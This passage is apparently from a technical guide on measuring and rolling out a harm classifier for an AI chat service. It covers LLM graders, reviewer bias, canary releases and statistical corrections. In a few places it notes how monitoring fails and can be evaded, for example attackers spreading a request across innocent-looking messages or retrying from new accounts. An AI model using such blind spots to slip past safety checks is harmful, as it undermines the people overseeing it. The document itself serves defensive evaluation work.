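The grader's false alarms now take time to read but don't bias the count, so the staff can tell it to mark anything doubtful. If that raised its sensitivity to 97% and its false-positive rate to 3%, it would mark about 1,160 conversations a day, enough work for six reviewers. Pinterest uses its grader's labels directly, so it has the opposite incentive and writes its prompts to keep false positives low.

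#### Checking what the grader clears

People also need to read a random sample of the conversations that the grader clears, because its misses may follow a pattern. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic check flagged none. The language model grading the conversations often described the problem in its notes, but its scoring form had no suitable category, and the final check ignored the form. Most of the missed problems depended on several messages taken together, such as a customer confirming an order proposed three messages earlier. The same weakness could help attackers who spread a request over several innocent-looking messages. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't help here, because there are no flags to scale up.

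For each cell, the full estimate is:

harmful = confirmed + (cleared / checked) × harmful found in the check

The most important check is in the old-only cell, where any harmful conversations the labels missed would count in the old classifier's favour. Nine or more a day would cancel the new classifier's apparent lead. To rule that out, people would have to read about 11,200 cleared conversations over two weeks and find no harmful ones, which would take four more reviewers. Each harmful conversation they found would count as 42 over the two weeks, or 3 a day, so finding one would widen the uncertainty considerably but not reverse the result.

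#### Mistakes by the reviewers

Reviewers can reintroduce the original problem by agreeing with the grader too readily. The grader produces 300 more false alarms a day in the old-only cell than in the new-only cell. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of false alarms, the daily totals would be 21.5 for the old-only cell and 15.5 for the new-only cell, and the old classifier would seem to lead by 6. The new classifier stays ahead only if reviewers wrongly confirm less than about 3%.

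In one of Pinterest's policy areas, a vote of three models had a false-positive rate 2.7 points below a single reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the harmless items in the test as harmful. Most of the model's false positives at Pinterest are borderline cases, which people find hard to judge. A second reviewer should therefore read everything the first confirms, perhaps 40 conversations a day, and an expert should settle any disagreement.

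Reviewers shouldn't see the grader's verdict either. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed it, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people's answers towards the grader's. Mixing marked and cleared conversations in one queue keeps reviewers from guessing the verdict.

### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, people label a small random sample and the grader labels everything. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the true rate by taking the grader's average over all N items and subtracting its average error on the n items that people labelled:

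estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Here f is the grader's label, y is the human label, and both are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first sum covers all items and the second covers only the human-labelled sample.

Suppose the staff want to know what share of the old classifier's 40,000 daily flags are ordinary health questions. The grader's labels give 34%. People label a random 500 of the flags and find that the grader wrongly labeled 35 of them as ordinary health questions and missed 15 real ones. It therefore overstates the share by 20 in 500, or 4 points, and the corrected estimate is 30%.

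The subtraction removes the grader's bias however bad the grader is, provided that the human labels are correct and come from a random sample. The estimate's variance is:

Var(f)/N + Var(f − y)/n

In the example, the standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 from the 500 human labels alone. People would have to label about 1,040 flags to do as well without the grader. Using the grader narrows the interval whenever the estimate's variance is smaller than Var(y)/n, the variance from the human labels alone. With a large N, that means the grader's errors must vary less than the labels do.

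The human-labelled conversations also have to be new to the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of the data used for the estimate. If staff adjust the grader's prompt until the grader does well on 500 conversations, its error rate on those 500 will understate its error rate on other conversations.

#### Why it helps so little with rare harm

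When harm is rare, even a small error rate in the grader can make the interval wider. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate the limit for a grader that makes false positives and false negatives at the same rate. For the method to help, the error rate must be below 25% if half of all items are positive, and below about 9.5% if a tenth are. In the old-only cell, where one conversation in 6,800 is harmful, the same formula gives a limit of about one error in 6,800. With the 1% false-positive rate used here, the interval would be about eight times as wide as one from human labels alone.

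A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's labels less weight when they are less informative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) reports that the best weight reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. The paper also gives a formula for R² in terms of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity. For the invented service, R² is 22% in the new-only cell and 1% in the old-only cell, which contributes most of the uncertainty.

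Even a saving of 1% is not guaranteed, because the staff have to estimate the best weight from the same few human labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone. For normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. The correlation in the old-only cell is about 0.11, which would require 88 human labels. But harm there is far from normally distributed, and 88 conversations would almost never include a harmful one, so the real requirement must be much higher. The paper also finds that the interval tends to be too narrow when it is calculated in the usual way, with the same labels used for both the weight and the estimate.

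For more common outcomes, prediction-powered inference is usually a better choice than the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, using human labels for 10% of the data. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, gave 90% intervals that were about 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true value about 90% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information about a percentage. Raw grades did worst, and for some combinations of grader and chatbots their intervals never contained the true value. However, the lowest prevalence in the paper's simulations was 10%, far above any on the invented service.

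The staff could use prediction-powered inference to sort flags by subject or to estimate how many blocked users had ordinary questions. For misses, having people read everything the grader marks works much better, because nearly all the conversations they would label in a random sample are obviously harmless.

### OpenAI's figures for rare mental-health conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of rare conversation, along with the improvement after an update to its GPT-5 model:

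| Signs of | Users in a week | Messages | Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

The two columns on replies aren't directly comparable because the live-traffic figures compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the experts compared it with an older model, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations. In the suicide row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

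OpenAI warns that with conversations this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. For example, a grader that wrongly marked one harmless message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if no user showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of these conversations, but it doesn't publish its false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how much of each figure comes from false positives.

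More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, and they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If two experts make mistakes independently and equally often, 75% agreement means that each is wrong about 15% of the time. Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences of professional opinion, which more checking would not remove.

Automated grading showed a larger improvement than the expert review. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded replies to a set of difficult mental-health conversations, and the share without disallowed content rose from 27% to 93%. The larger gain doesn't prove that the graders were too generous, because the two tests compared the new model with different earlier models. Having clinicians label a random sample of the same replies would have shown whether they were.

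On the invented service, the staff could compare the classifiers twice, counting conversations with disputed labels as harmful the first time and harmless the second. If the new classifier does better both times, they don't need to settle the disputes before deciding.

### Graders that share a classifier's blind spots

A grader built from the same material as one of the classifiers will tend to favour that classifier. For example, a company might well use the same language model to write the new classifier's training examples and to grade the comparison. In that case, the grader is likely to label the harmful conversations in the old-only cell as harmless, because the new classifier missed them and the grader tends to miss the same things.

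Suppose the two classifiers are equally good, with 10 harmful conversations a day in each cell, but the grader marks 95% of those in the new-only cell and only half of those in the old-only cell. Reviewers who correctly label everything the grader marks would find 9.5 harmful conversations a day in the new-only cell and 5 in the old-only cell. After two weeks, the new classifier would seem better by more than 4 standard errors, even though human reviewers had confirmed every conversation in the count.

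Language models show this kind of favouritism in other tasks. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes graders that are overconfident in answers from models of their own family, and proposes a way to adjust their confidence for many such groups at once. The adjustment needs either labelled groups or internal information that captures the pattern of errors, so it may not remove a bias that nobody has noticed.

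Using a grader from another developer makes shared blind spots less likely but doesn't rule them out. A better check is to test the grader on conversations identified as harmful by other means, such as confirmed user reports. If the grader marks as harmful 45 of 50 reported conversations that only the new classifier flagged, but 25 of 50 that only the old one flagged, the staff should stop using the grader for this comparison.

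### Reviewers who rarely see harm

People searching for something rare miss it more often than they would if it were common. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and know it mainly from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in luggage X-rays. After many images without a target, people tend to give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting one. Reading conversations is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ, but the conditions are similar.

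The effect can bias the comparison if reviewers work through the cells separately. About one in four marked conversations in the new-only cell is harmful, compared with one in 77 in the old-only cell. Suppose again that the classifiers are equally good, with 10 harmful conversations a day in each cell, and that the grader marks 9 of each. If reviewers miss 10% of the harm in the new-only batch and 40% in the old-only batch, they will find 8.1 harmful conversations a day in the first and 5.4 in the second. Over two weeks, this gap is enough to make the new classifier look significantly better. Shuffling the two cells together and hiding the classifiers' decisions from reviewers removes the difference in miss rates.

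Shuffling doesn't help much with conversations the grader has cleared, because only about one in 18,800 of them is harmful. For these, the staff can add known harmful conversations to the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. This makes harm less rare for the reviewers and measures how much they miss. If they miss 20 of 100 planted conversations, their miss rate is about 20%, give or take 8 percentage points. The planted conversations need to be as subtle as the harm classifiers miss, since obvious ones would make the reviewers look more reliable than they are.

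Finding no harm in a sample is also less reassuring if reviewers miss some of it. If they miss 30% of harmful conversations, the upper limit for the "neither" cell rises from about 2,100 a day to about 3,000.

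## Releasing the new classifier to part of the traffic

In a canary, the new classifier acts on a small, randomly chosen part of live traffic while the old one handles the rest. The staff already know from a shadow run which conversations the new classifier would flag. They use the canary to learn whether the blocking works, how long it takes, and what users do when they are blocked.

### What real blocks reveal

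Changes to software or its configuration trigger most of Google's incidents, according to *Canarying Releases*, Google's guide for engineers. CloudKitchens, which processes restaurant orders, traced well over 75% of its outages to bad releases. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* (Dauginis and Chen) reports that canaries, which release a change to part of the traffic first, stopped more than 1,100 bad releases at the company in the third quarter of 2025.

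Staff need separate counts for each arm, because a fault in the new classifier can be hard to see in the total for the whole service. Suppose a configuration error stops the new classifier from flagging anything in a 1% canary. Across the whole service, flags fall from 39,700 a day to 39,600, which nobody would notice. Within the canary, they fall from 100 a day to none. If traffic is steady, a working classifier would go a given hour without a flag only about 1.5% of the time.

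The canary also measures delay more accurately than a shadow run. In a shadow run, users never wait for the new classifier, and it may seem faster than it is because the old one has just loaded the same files into a shared cache. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes canaries at Netflix that compare the whole distribution of delays instead of the average. One test took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly, and another took 11 seconds to detect a fall in successful starts. Netflix's older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. However, the new method still depends on a rapid stream of events, and missed harmful conversations arrive at a rate of only a few a day.

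Some faults affect only the people the system acts on. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) tested a system that chooses how Instagram and Facebook respond to accounts suspected of scraping (copying user data automatically). One possible response was to ask the account's owner for photos of their face, but a bug left some owners unable to complete the check, a problem that even a perfect detector would not have fixed.

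In a two-week test on Instagram, the system cut scraping by 59%. Bug reports, which the team used as a sign of wrongful enforcement, rose by 12% (p = 0.089). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about −2% to +26%, though Wilson and colleagues describe the result as no degradation. A result like this would fail under the invented service's plan, which allows appeals to rise by less than 10%.

Attackers may not respond until a release is large enough to hinder them. In spring 2023 the same team added a warning that suspected scrapers on Instagram had to acknowledge before continuing. In a two-week test it reduced scraping by 15%, so the team extended it to more accounts. A month later the system selected the warning 4% of the time, down from 13%, because some scrapers had learned to get past it almost immediately. Total scraping still fell by 24% over that month, but this is a before-and-after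 comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

### Stages and a control group

A release plan for the invented service might look like this:

| Stage | New classifier | Old classifier (control) | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | Several hours | Find crashes, failed blocks and runaway flagging |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | Two days | Measure delay and flag rates, and see the first appeals |
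| 3 | 10% | 10% | Several days | Measure retries and appeals, and test the hardware under load |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | At least a week | Compare misses and abandonment |
| 5 | 95% | 5% | A month | Watch for attackers adapting |

In stages 1 to 3, the rest of the traffic also stays on the old classifier. The early stages have too little traffic to compare the two classifiers' misses, but they can reveal obvious faults. In stage 2, the new classifier blocks about 40 people a day whom the old one would have let through, so after two days the staff can begin to see how such people react.

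The control group has to run at the same time as the canary, because traffic changes from week to week. CloudKitchens also starts fresh copies of the old software alongside the new, because newly started software can use memory and caches differently from software that has been running for days.

Comparing the arms isn't enough if they share hardware. Google's tool for analysing canaries checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy (ACM Queue, 2018). If the new classifier overloads a shared server, replies slow down in both arms and the difference may look small. Dauginis and Chen describe a worse case, in which a release changed a data format to one that the old software couldn't read. The canary had fewer errors than the control because it was causing the control's errors. The staff should also set absolute limits for the whole service,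 such as a maximum delay.

#### Checking the split

Before reading any results, the staff should check that each group is the size they intended. Wilson and colleagues gave each account an equal chance of joining either group and got groups of 546,289 and 545,949 accounts. Two such groups typically differ by chance by about the square root of their total, here about 1,045, so a difference of 340 is unremarkable.

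Suppose the example service has 5 million active accounts and assigns 1% to each arm. If the logs show 50,000 accounts in the old arm and 49,000 in the new one, the difference is more than three times what chance typically produces. The new classifier may be crashing on some accounts before the service logs them. Those accounts may be unusual, so the staff should find the cause instead of adjusting the totals.

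The check should count accounts at the moment they are assigned. Conversation counts can differ even when assignment works correctly, because a blocked user may start another conversation or leave. It also helps to compare the two groups' flag rates from the week before the canary, when the old classifier handled both. The new classifier can't have caused a large difference in that week.

### How many misses the test needs

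The arms contain different conversations, so McNemar's paired test doesn't apply. The conditional binomial test compares two event counts instead. If misses occur independently, each arm's count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. Given the total number of misses, n, the number in the new arm then follows a binomial distribution, like n tosses of a weighted coin. The chance that any one miss falls in the new arm is:

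p = (new arm's traffic × new miss rate) / (the same product summed over both arms)

If the classifiers miss equally often, p is simply the new arm's share of the traffic in the test. For k misses in the new arm, the one-sided p-value is the probability of k or fewer:

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, r) pʳ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ, for r from 0 to k

*Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) traces this test to a paper from 1940. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) derives it for failures observed over unequal lengths of time. Vaccine researchers use the same reasoning to compare infections in two groups.

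In the 30-day trial with 1% of traffic in each arm, the old classifier missed 6 harmful conversations and the new one missed 3. If the two were equally good, the new one would have 3 or fewer of the 9 misses 25% of the time.

To size the test, let p₀ be the value of p if the classifiers are equal and p₁ its value if the new one halves misses. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the required total is:

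n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

With equal arms, p₀ is 1/2 and p₁ is 1/3, so n is about 68. The exact version of the test needs a few more. Unequal arms need more misses in total but can still finish sooner, because a large control group collects its share quickly:

| New classifier | Old classifier | Misses needed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 68 | 230 |
| 1% | 99% | 2,600 | 130 |
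| 10% | 10% | 68 | 23 |
| 10% | 90% | 270 | 14 |
| 50% | 50% | 68 | 5 |

These times assume that someone finds and correctly labels every miss, and that no attacker causes several of them. The shadow run could detect the same improvement with one day of full labelling. During the canary, the staff should therefore have both classifiers score every conversation, let only the assigned one act, and keep labelling the disagreement set. The paired count then remains the best evidence about misses, and the comparison between arms mainly tests whether real blocks change the result.

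Measuring abandonment also requires a large test. If 5% of users ordinarily fail to return within a week, showing that the new classifier raises that share by less than 0.1 percentage points takes about 750,000 accounts in each arm, or 15% of the service's accounts per arm. With 1% of accounts in each arm, chance alone typically moves the difference by 0.14 points, which is more than the 0.1-point margin.

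### Limiting exposure or learning quickly

Google recommends releasing first to a small share of traffic, judging that stage only on the clearest signs of trouble, and increasing the share as confidence grows. The damage from a bad release is proportional to the traffic it reaches. If a release fails on 20% of the requests it handles and receives 5% of traffic, it causes only 1% of all requests to fail.

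LinkedIn engineers Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, recommend leaving the stages with few users as soon as the risk looks low, then spending at least a week at 50%, because a single day over-represents heavy users. They found that experiments at the company went through four stages on average and spent nearly as long at 5% of users as at 50%. An even split is the most informative because the variance of a comparison is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), where q is the new version's share of traffic. A 1% share has about 25 times the variance of an even split.

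Keeping a release at a small share of traffic can also do more damage than it prevents. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Running it for two weeks on 10% of users would lose more money than running it for two days on 50%, and only the two-day run would detect the loss.

The same is true of misses. Suppose the new classifier is worse and misses 40 harmful conversations a day instead of 20. Equal arms again need about 68 misses, about 45 in the new arm and 23 in the old one. The new classifier will therefore let through about 22 or 23 extra harmful conversations before the staff have an 80% chance of detecting the problem. This number is the same whether each arm gets 1% of traffic, which takes 113 days, or 50%, which takes just over two. If the new classifier gets 1% and the other 99% is the control, the harm falls to about 10 extra misses over 50 days.

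Small stages are much better at limiting damage that shows up quickly. If a fault made the new classifier block everything, a 1% canary would block about 70 conversations a minute and a 50% canary about 3,500. Most of the benefit comes in the first hours, which is a good reason to start small but a poor reason to stay there for a month. (Neither approach helps with harms so severe and rare that the canary will never contain one.)

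The old classifier may also be the greater risk. If the company is replacing it because attackers have found a way past it, a 1% canary leaves 99% of traffic open to them. The staff might then accept more false positives from a barely tested classifier for a few days. For the same reason, stage 5 should not keep 5% of users on a classifier with a known weakness. Even if the old classifier has no known weakness, keeping that control group results in about 15 extra misses a month on the invented service.

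*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) gives a method for expanding a release as quickly as a chosen level of risk allows. The staff set a limit on total harm and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, say 5%. They divide that chance among the stages, so each of four equal stages gets about 1.3%. After each stage, the method estimates how much more harm the limit allows. It then calculates the largest group that can get the new classifier next, up to half of traffic, while keeping the chance of exceeding the limit within that stage's share.

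A rough version of the method shows how the shadow run allows a larger release. With a budget of 20 extra misses and no evidence, the staff would have to allow for the possibility that the new classifier catches nothing, which would mean 80 extra misses a day on full traffic. A 1% canary could then use up the budget in 25 days. If the shadow run has shown that the new classifier misses at most 5 more a day than the old one, half of the traffic could use it for 8 days within the same budget. The formal method needs outcomes that staff can measure after each stage, so it suits blocks and appeals better than misses. It also assumes that what happens to one user doesn't affect another, which is doubtful when some users are attackers.

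### Message, conversation, account or organisation

The staff have to choose what the service assigns at random.

| Unit | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Most units | Both classifiers act within one conversation |
| Conversation | Many units, and each has one classifier | A blocked user can start again and get the other classifier |
| Account | Retries on the account stay in one arm | An attacker can open another account |
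| Organisation | Colleagues and shared tools stay in one arm | Few units, of very different sizes |

Assigning each message separately to the old or new classifier is a poor choice for testing a safety classifier. If the old classifier blocks a message and the user rewrites it, the rewritten version may go to the new classifier. Some services also send everything to a substitute model for a while after a flag, so the substitute model may answer a message assigned to the new classifier because the old one flagged an earlier message.

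Assigning traffic to the two classifiers by conversation is acceptable for measuring delay and flag rates, but not for measuring retries and abandonment, because the same person would be in both arms.

Accounts are the best default unit for assigning traffic to a classifier, and Wilson and colleagues used them at Meta. For business customers, the staff should usually assign the whole organisation together, since an administrator who sees unexplained differences between colleagues will complain, and one program may send requests for thousands of people. Assigning whole organisations makes the results much noisier. If each organisation has m = 1,000 conversations and the correlation between conversations within an organisation, ρ, is only 0.01, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, or about 11. A test of 100,000 conversations then gives as much information as about 9,100 independent ones.

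### Attackers who cross between the arms

In statistics, interference means that the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. For example, an attacker blocked by the new classifier may open a second account that is assigned to the old one. The new classifier's block can then increase the number of attacks the old classifier misses.

Take 100 attackers who, as in the earlier example, each make up to ten independent attempts, and who stop once they succeed.

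| Successful attackers | Old classifier | New classifier | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier handles all traffic | 89 | 65 | 27% |
| Even split, retries stay in the same arm | 45 | 33 | 27% |
| Even split, each retry goes to a random arm | 54 | 27 | 50% |

If attackers' retries can freely reach either classifier, the new classifier appears to halve successful attacks in the experiment. The staff would then expect about 54 of every 100 attackers to succeed after full release, but 65 would. During the experiment, attackers whom the new classifier stops often succeed later against the old one, which they can't do once the old one is gone. With unlimited attempts, every attacker would eventually succeed against either classifier, yet the experiment would still show successful attacks falling by half.

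The direction of the result is correct here, which may be enough for some decisions. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) studies online marketplaces, where customers in both arms compete for the same stock. It shows that an ordinary test keeps its intended false alarm rate if the change moves every customer's chance of booking in the same direction, whatever is in stock. A new classifier that is better against some attacks and worse against others doesn't meet the equivalent condition. The size of the effect also matters when staff weigh fewer misses against more false positives.

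Comparing the stages can help detect interference. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) proposes a test that combines data from successive stages and requires no knowledge of how the interference works. In the example with random retries, the old arm's misses per conversation initially assigned to it would rise by about 20% between a 1% canary and an even split, even with the old classifier unchanged, because more attackers would move to it from the growing new arm. A new jailbreak could cause the same rise, so the staff should check whether the extra misses come from recently opened accounts.

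#### Assigning clusters or alternating periods

Cluster assignment puts linked accounts in the same arm. The service might link accounts that share a payment card, a device or a network address. This works well against careless attackers, but careful ones hide these links. A university's shared network could also join thousands of unrelated people into one cluster.

Another approach is to switch the whole service between classifiers, for example by choosing one at random each day. An attacker who makes all ten attempts in one day then meets only one classifier, however many accounts they open, and the comparison gives the correct 27%. This doesn't work if the attacker waits until the next day to try again, or if a wording discovered on an old-classifier day also works the next day. The staff should discard data from the first hour or two after each switch, when blocks made before the switch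 may still affect conversations.

Alternating days also exposes every user to the new classifier, so it can only be used after the small release stages. It also provides few independent units, since two weeks give about 210 misses but only 14 days, and one busy attacker or viral jailbreak can distort a whole day. Assigning each account to one classifier, with accounts known to be linked kept together, is probably the better main design. If the old arm's misses rise as the canary grows, a few alternating days could then check for crossing between the arms.

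### What a block hides

Once a classifier blocks a conversation, nobody can see how it would have continued. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it using the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether the defendant would have appeared in court. Lenders have the same problem with the loans they refuse, and social media companies with the posts they remove.

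Payment companies have a direct remedy. In Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, the payments company Stripe describes letting a small random share of would-be blocks through and waiting to see whether the cardholder reports fraud. Manapat's example has a million payments, of which the model would block 100,000:

- Stripe lets 5% of the would-be blocks through, or 5,000 payments, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Precision is therefore 80%.
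- Each of the 4,000 stands for 20 payments, so the model flagged about 80,000 fraudulent ones.
- Among the 900,000 payments below the threshold, 10,000 were fraudulent.
- Recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%.

A better version lets through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. Each released payment then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of release, the same correction the staff use for their labelled samples. Stripe's estimates sometimes jumped because a single released payment could count as 10,000 payments. Fraudsters also retry declined cards, so Manapat recommends letting through or blocking a whole payment session rather than deciding on each attempt separately.

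The released payments can be used to evaluate any number of candidate models, whereas a canary tests only one. They also prevent a problem with retraining. Manapat describes a model that looked much worse when it was retrained a year later on data collected while the earlier model was blocking suspected fraud. The decline could easily have been mistaken for a sign that fraudsters had adapted.

Random release is useful because it meets the usual conditions for estimating hidden outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only if recorded information accounts for which cases have known outcomes and every kind of case has some chance of having one. If a decision-maker also used unrecorded information, the paper can give only a range for some measures.

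#### When letting harm through is defensible

Releasing a random 1% of the old classifier's blocks on the invented service would let 400 conversations a day continue. Over a month, about 24 of these would be harmful. Since each released conversation represents 100 blocked ones, the staff would estimate that the old classifier caught 2,400 harmful conversations that month, with a standard error of about 490. They would also learn what the harmless users went on to do.

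Randomly releasing some blocked cases is defensible for spam, mild insults and small frauds, where each case does little damage and the company can undo it or compensate the victim. Manapat suggests that a payment company, which can refund money, think of the cost as a monthly budget for fraud. The release probability should be zero for child sexual abuse material, help with weapons, and encouragement of suicide, even though the staff then lose the unbiased estimate. The people harmed would not have agreed to the experiment, and no refund would repair the damage.

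A safety team needs random release less than a payment company does, because a reviewer can often label a blocked request from its text alone, whereas a blocked payment looks much like any other payment. For doubtful cases, the service can hold a random sample of blocked requests for immediate human review and release only those the reviewer judges harmless. Those users wait longer for an answer, but the service doesn't knowingly let harm through. Where even the text is dangerous to handle, staff can use test requests written by specialists, though these show only how the classifier handles attacks the specialists thought of.

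Existing differences between decision-makers can also replace deliberate release. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses them when no one can collect new outcomes. If appeals go to reviewers at random and some reviewers are more lenient, their extra approvals show what happens to cases that stricter reviewers would have kept blocked. Without further assumptions, this method may give only upper and lower bounds, and it covers only users who appeal.

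The canary itself provides some of the missing outcomes. In an even split, about 17,000 of the conversations that only the old classifier flags fall in the new arm each day and continue normally, while the old classifier blocks a similar 17,000 in the old arm. Comparing the two groups shows what the old classifier's extra blocks prevent and how they burden users. An even split is a form of random release, and about 2.5 of the 17,000 released conversations are harmful, so for the most serious harms the staff should keep the old classifier blocking in both arms. The 6,000 conversations a day that both classifiers flag are blocked in either arm, so the canary can't show how they would have continued.

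## Reducing noise in the comparison

In a canary, the two classifiers act on different people. One arm may by chance get more heavy users, or more people who were about to leave anyway, and these differences can hide the classifier's effect. This hardly matters for the flag rate, which ten minutes of traffic can be enough to measure, but it matters a great deal for abandonment and misses. Several statistical methods remove some of this noise without more traffic. They can help a lot with abandonment, but much less with misses.

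### Adjusting for past behaviour

The best-known method is CUPED ("controlled experiment using pre-experiment data"). Deng, Xu and colleagues developed it for Microsoft's search engine Bing and described it in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*. Suppose accounts in the new arm average 0.05 more conversations a week than accounts in the old arm. If the same accounts already averaged 0.10 more in the week before the canary, the new classifier probably didn't cause the difference.

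Let Y be the difference between the arms during the canary and X the difference beforehand. CUPED subtracts a multiple of X:

adjusted difference = Y − θX

The classifier can't have changed the past, so X is zero on average and subtracting it adds no bias. With θ = 0.8, the apparent gain of 0.05 becomes a loss of 0.03. The variance of the adjusted difference is:

Var(Y) − 2θ Cov(X, Y) + θ² Var(X)

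This is smallest when θ = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). Substituting that value gives:

Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)² / Var(X) = Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²)

Adjusting for past behaviour removes a fraction ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the correlation between past and present behaviour, so weak correlations help little. A correlation of 0.3 removes only 9% of the variance, and halving the variance takes a correlation of 0.71. Bing achieved a reduction of about 50%, which let it run experiments with half as many users.

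Rare yes/no outcomes usually have low correlations. Suppose a share p of accounts appeals in any given week, and a share q of those accounts appeals again the following week. The correlation between the two weeks is:

ρ = (q − p) / (1 − p)

When p is tiny, the correlation is almost exactly q. If one in ten accounts that appealed last week appeals again this week, the correlation is about 0.1 and CUPED reduces the variance by about 1%. The same formula applies to misses, but the staff would also need to know which accounts had a miss last week.

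CUPED can even add noise when a company estimates a single θ from both arms together, as many do, and the change affects heavy and light users differently. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that using a single θ more than tripled the standard error in about 0.1% of experiments at ByteDance. The risk is greatest when the arms are very unequal in size. If the new classifier has 1% of traffic and the old one has 99%, the shared θ comes almost entirely from the old arm, while nearly all the noise comes from the new one. Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating θ separately in each arm.

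### Comparing only the accounts that can differ

The two classifiers treat only 38,000 of the 10 million daily conversations (0.38%) differently. The change can't directly affect the rest, but they still add noise to a service-wide average, so triggered analysis leaves them out.

The table covers abandonment in stage 3 of the release plan, with 10% of accounts in each arm. It assumes that a block raises the chance of leaving from 5% to 7%, and that the week's 266,000 disagreements all involve different accounts. "Triggered accounts" are those with a disagreement.

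| One week, each arm 10% of accounts | All accounts | Triggered accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in each arm | 500,000 | 26,600 |
| Fall in abandonment with the new classifier | 0.084 points | 1.58 points |
| Standard error | 0.044 points | 0.21 points |
| Standard errors from zero | 1.9 | 7.7 |

The service-wide average just misses significance, although the effect on the people concerned is large. To convert the triggered result back, the staff multiply it by the share of accounts that triggered:

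effect on all accounts = effect on triggered accounts × (triggered accounts / all accounts)

The plan's margin of 0.1 points across all accounts is therefore equivalent to about 1.9 points among triggered accounts. Testing for this margin takes about 2,500 triggered accounts in each arm, which a group of 47,000 accounts would supply in a week. Without triggering, the same test needs 750,000 accounts in each arm.

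The conversion is harder for measures that are averages within each user. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) gives an example with two users. A change saves the first user 100 milliseconds in one of two sessions, and the second user 20 milliseconds in one of ten. The true average saving is 26 milliseconds, but multiplying the average triggered saving by the average trigger rate gives 18. Scaling each user's result by that user's own trigger rate before averaging gives the correct figure.

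Deng and Hu show that triggered analysis amounts to CUPED with the unaffected traffic as the covariate and θ set to 1. In a Bing experiment that reached 5.3% of users, adjusting with the unaffected data left 4.4% of the original variance. Analyzing only the affected sessions left 1.75%, but this assumes that a change has no effect on later sessions. A block can make someone leave for good, so the staff should track the whole account.

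#### Finding the same accounts in both arms

Both classifiers score every conversation during the canary, so the staff can take the people whom only the old classifier flags and compare those in one arm with those in the other. Comparing the people whom the new classifier blocks with the people whom the old one blocks would be a mistake. Those are different groups, because most of the old classifier's flags are conversations that the new one would let through.

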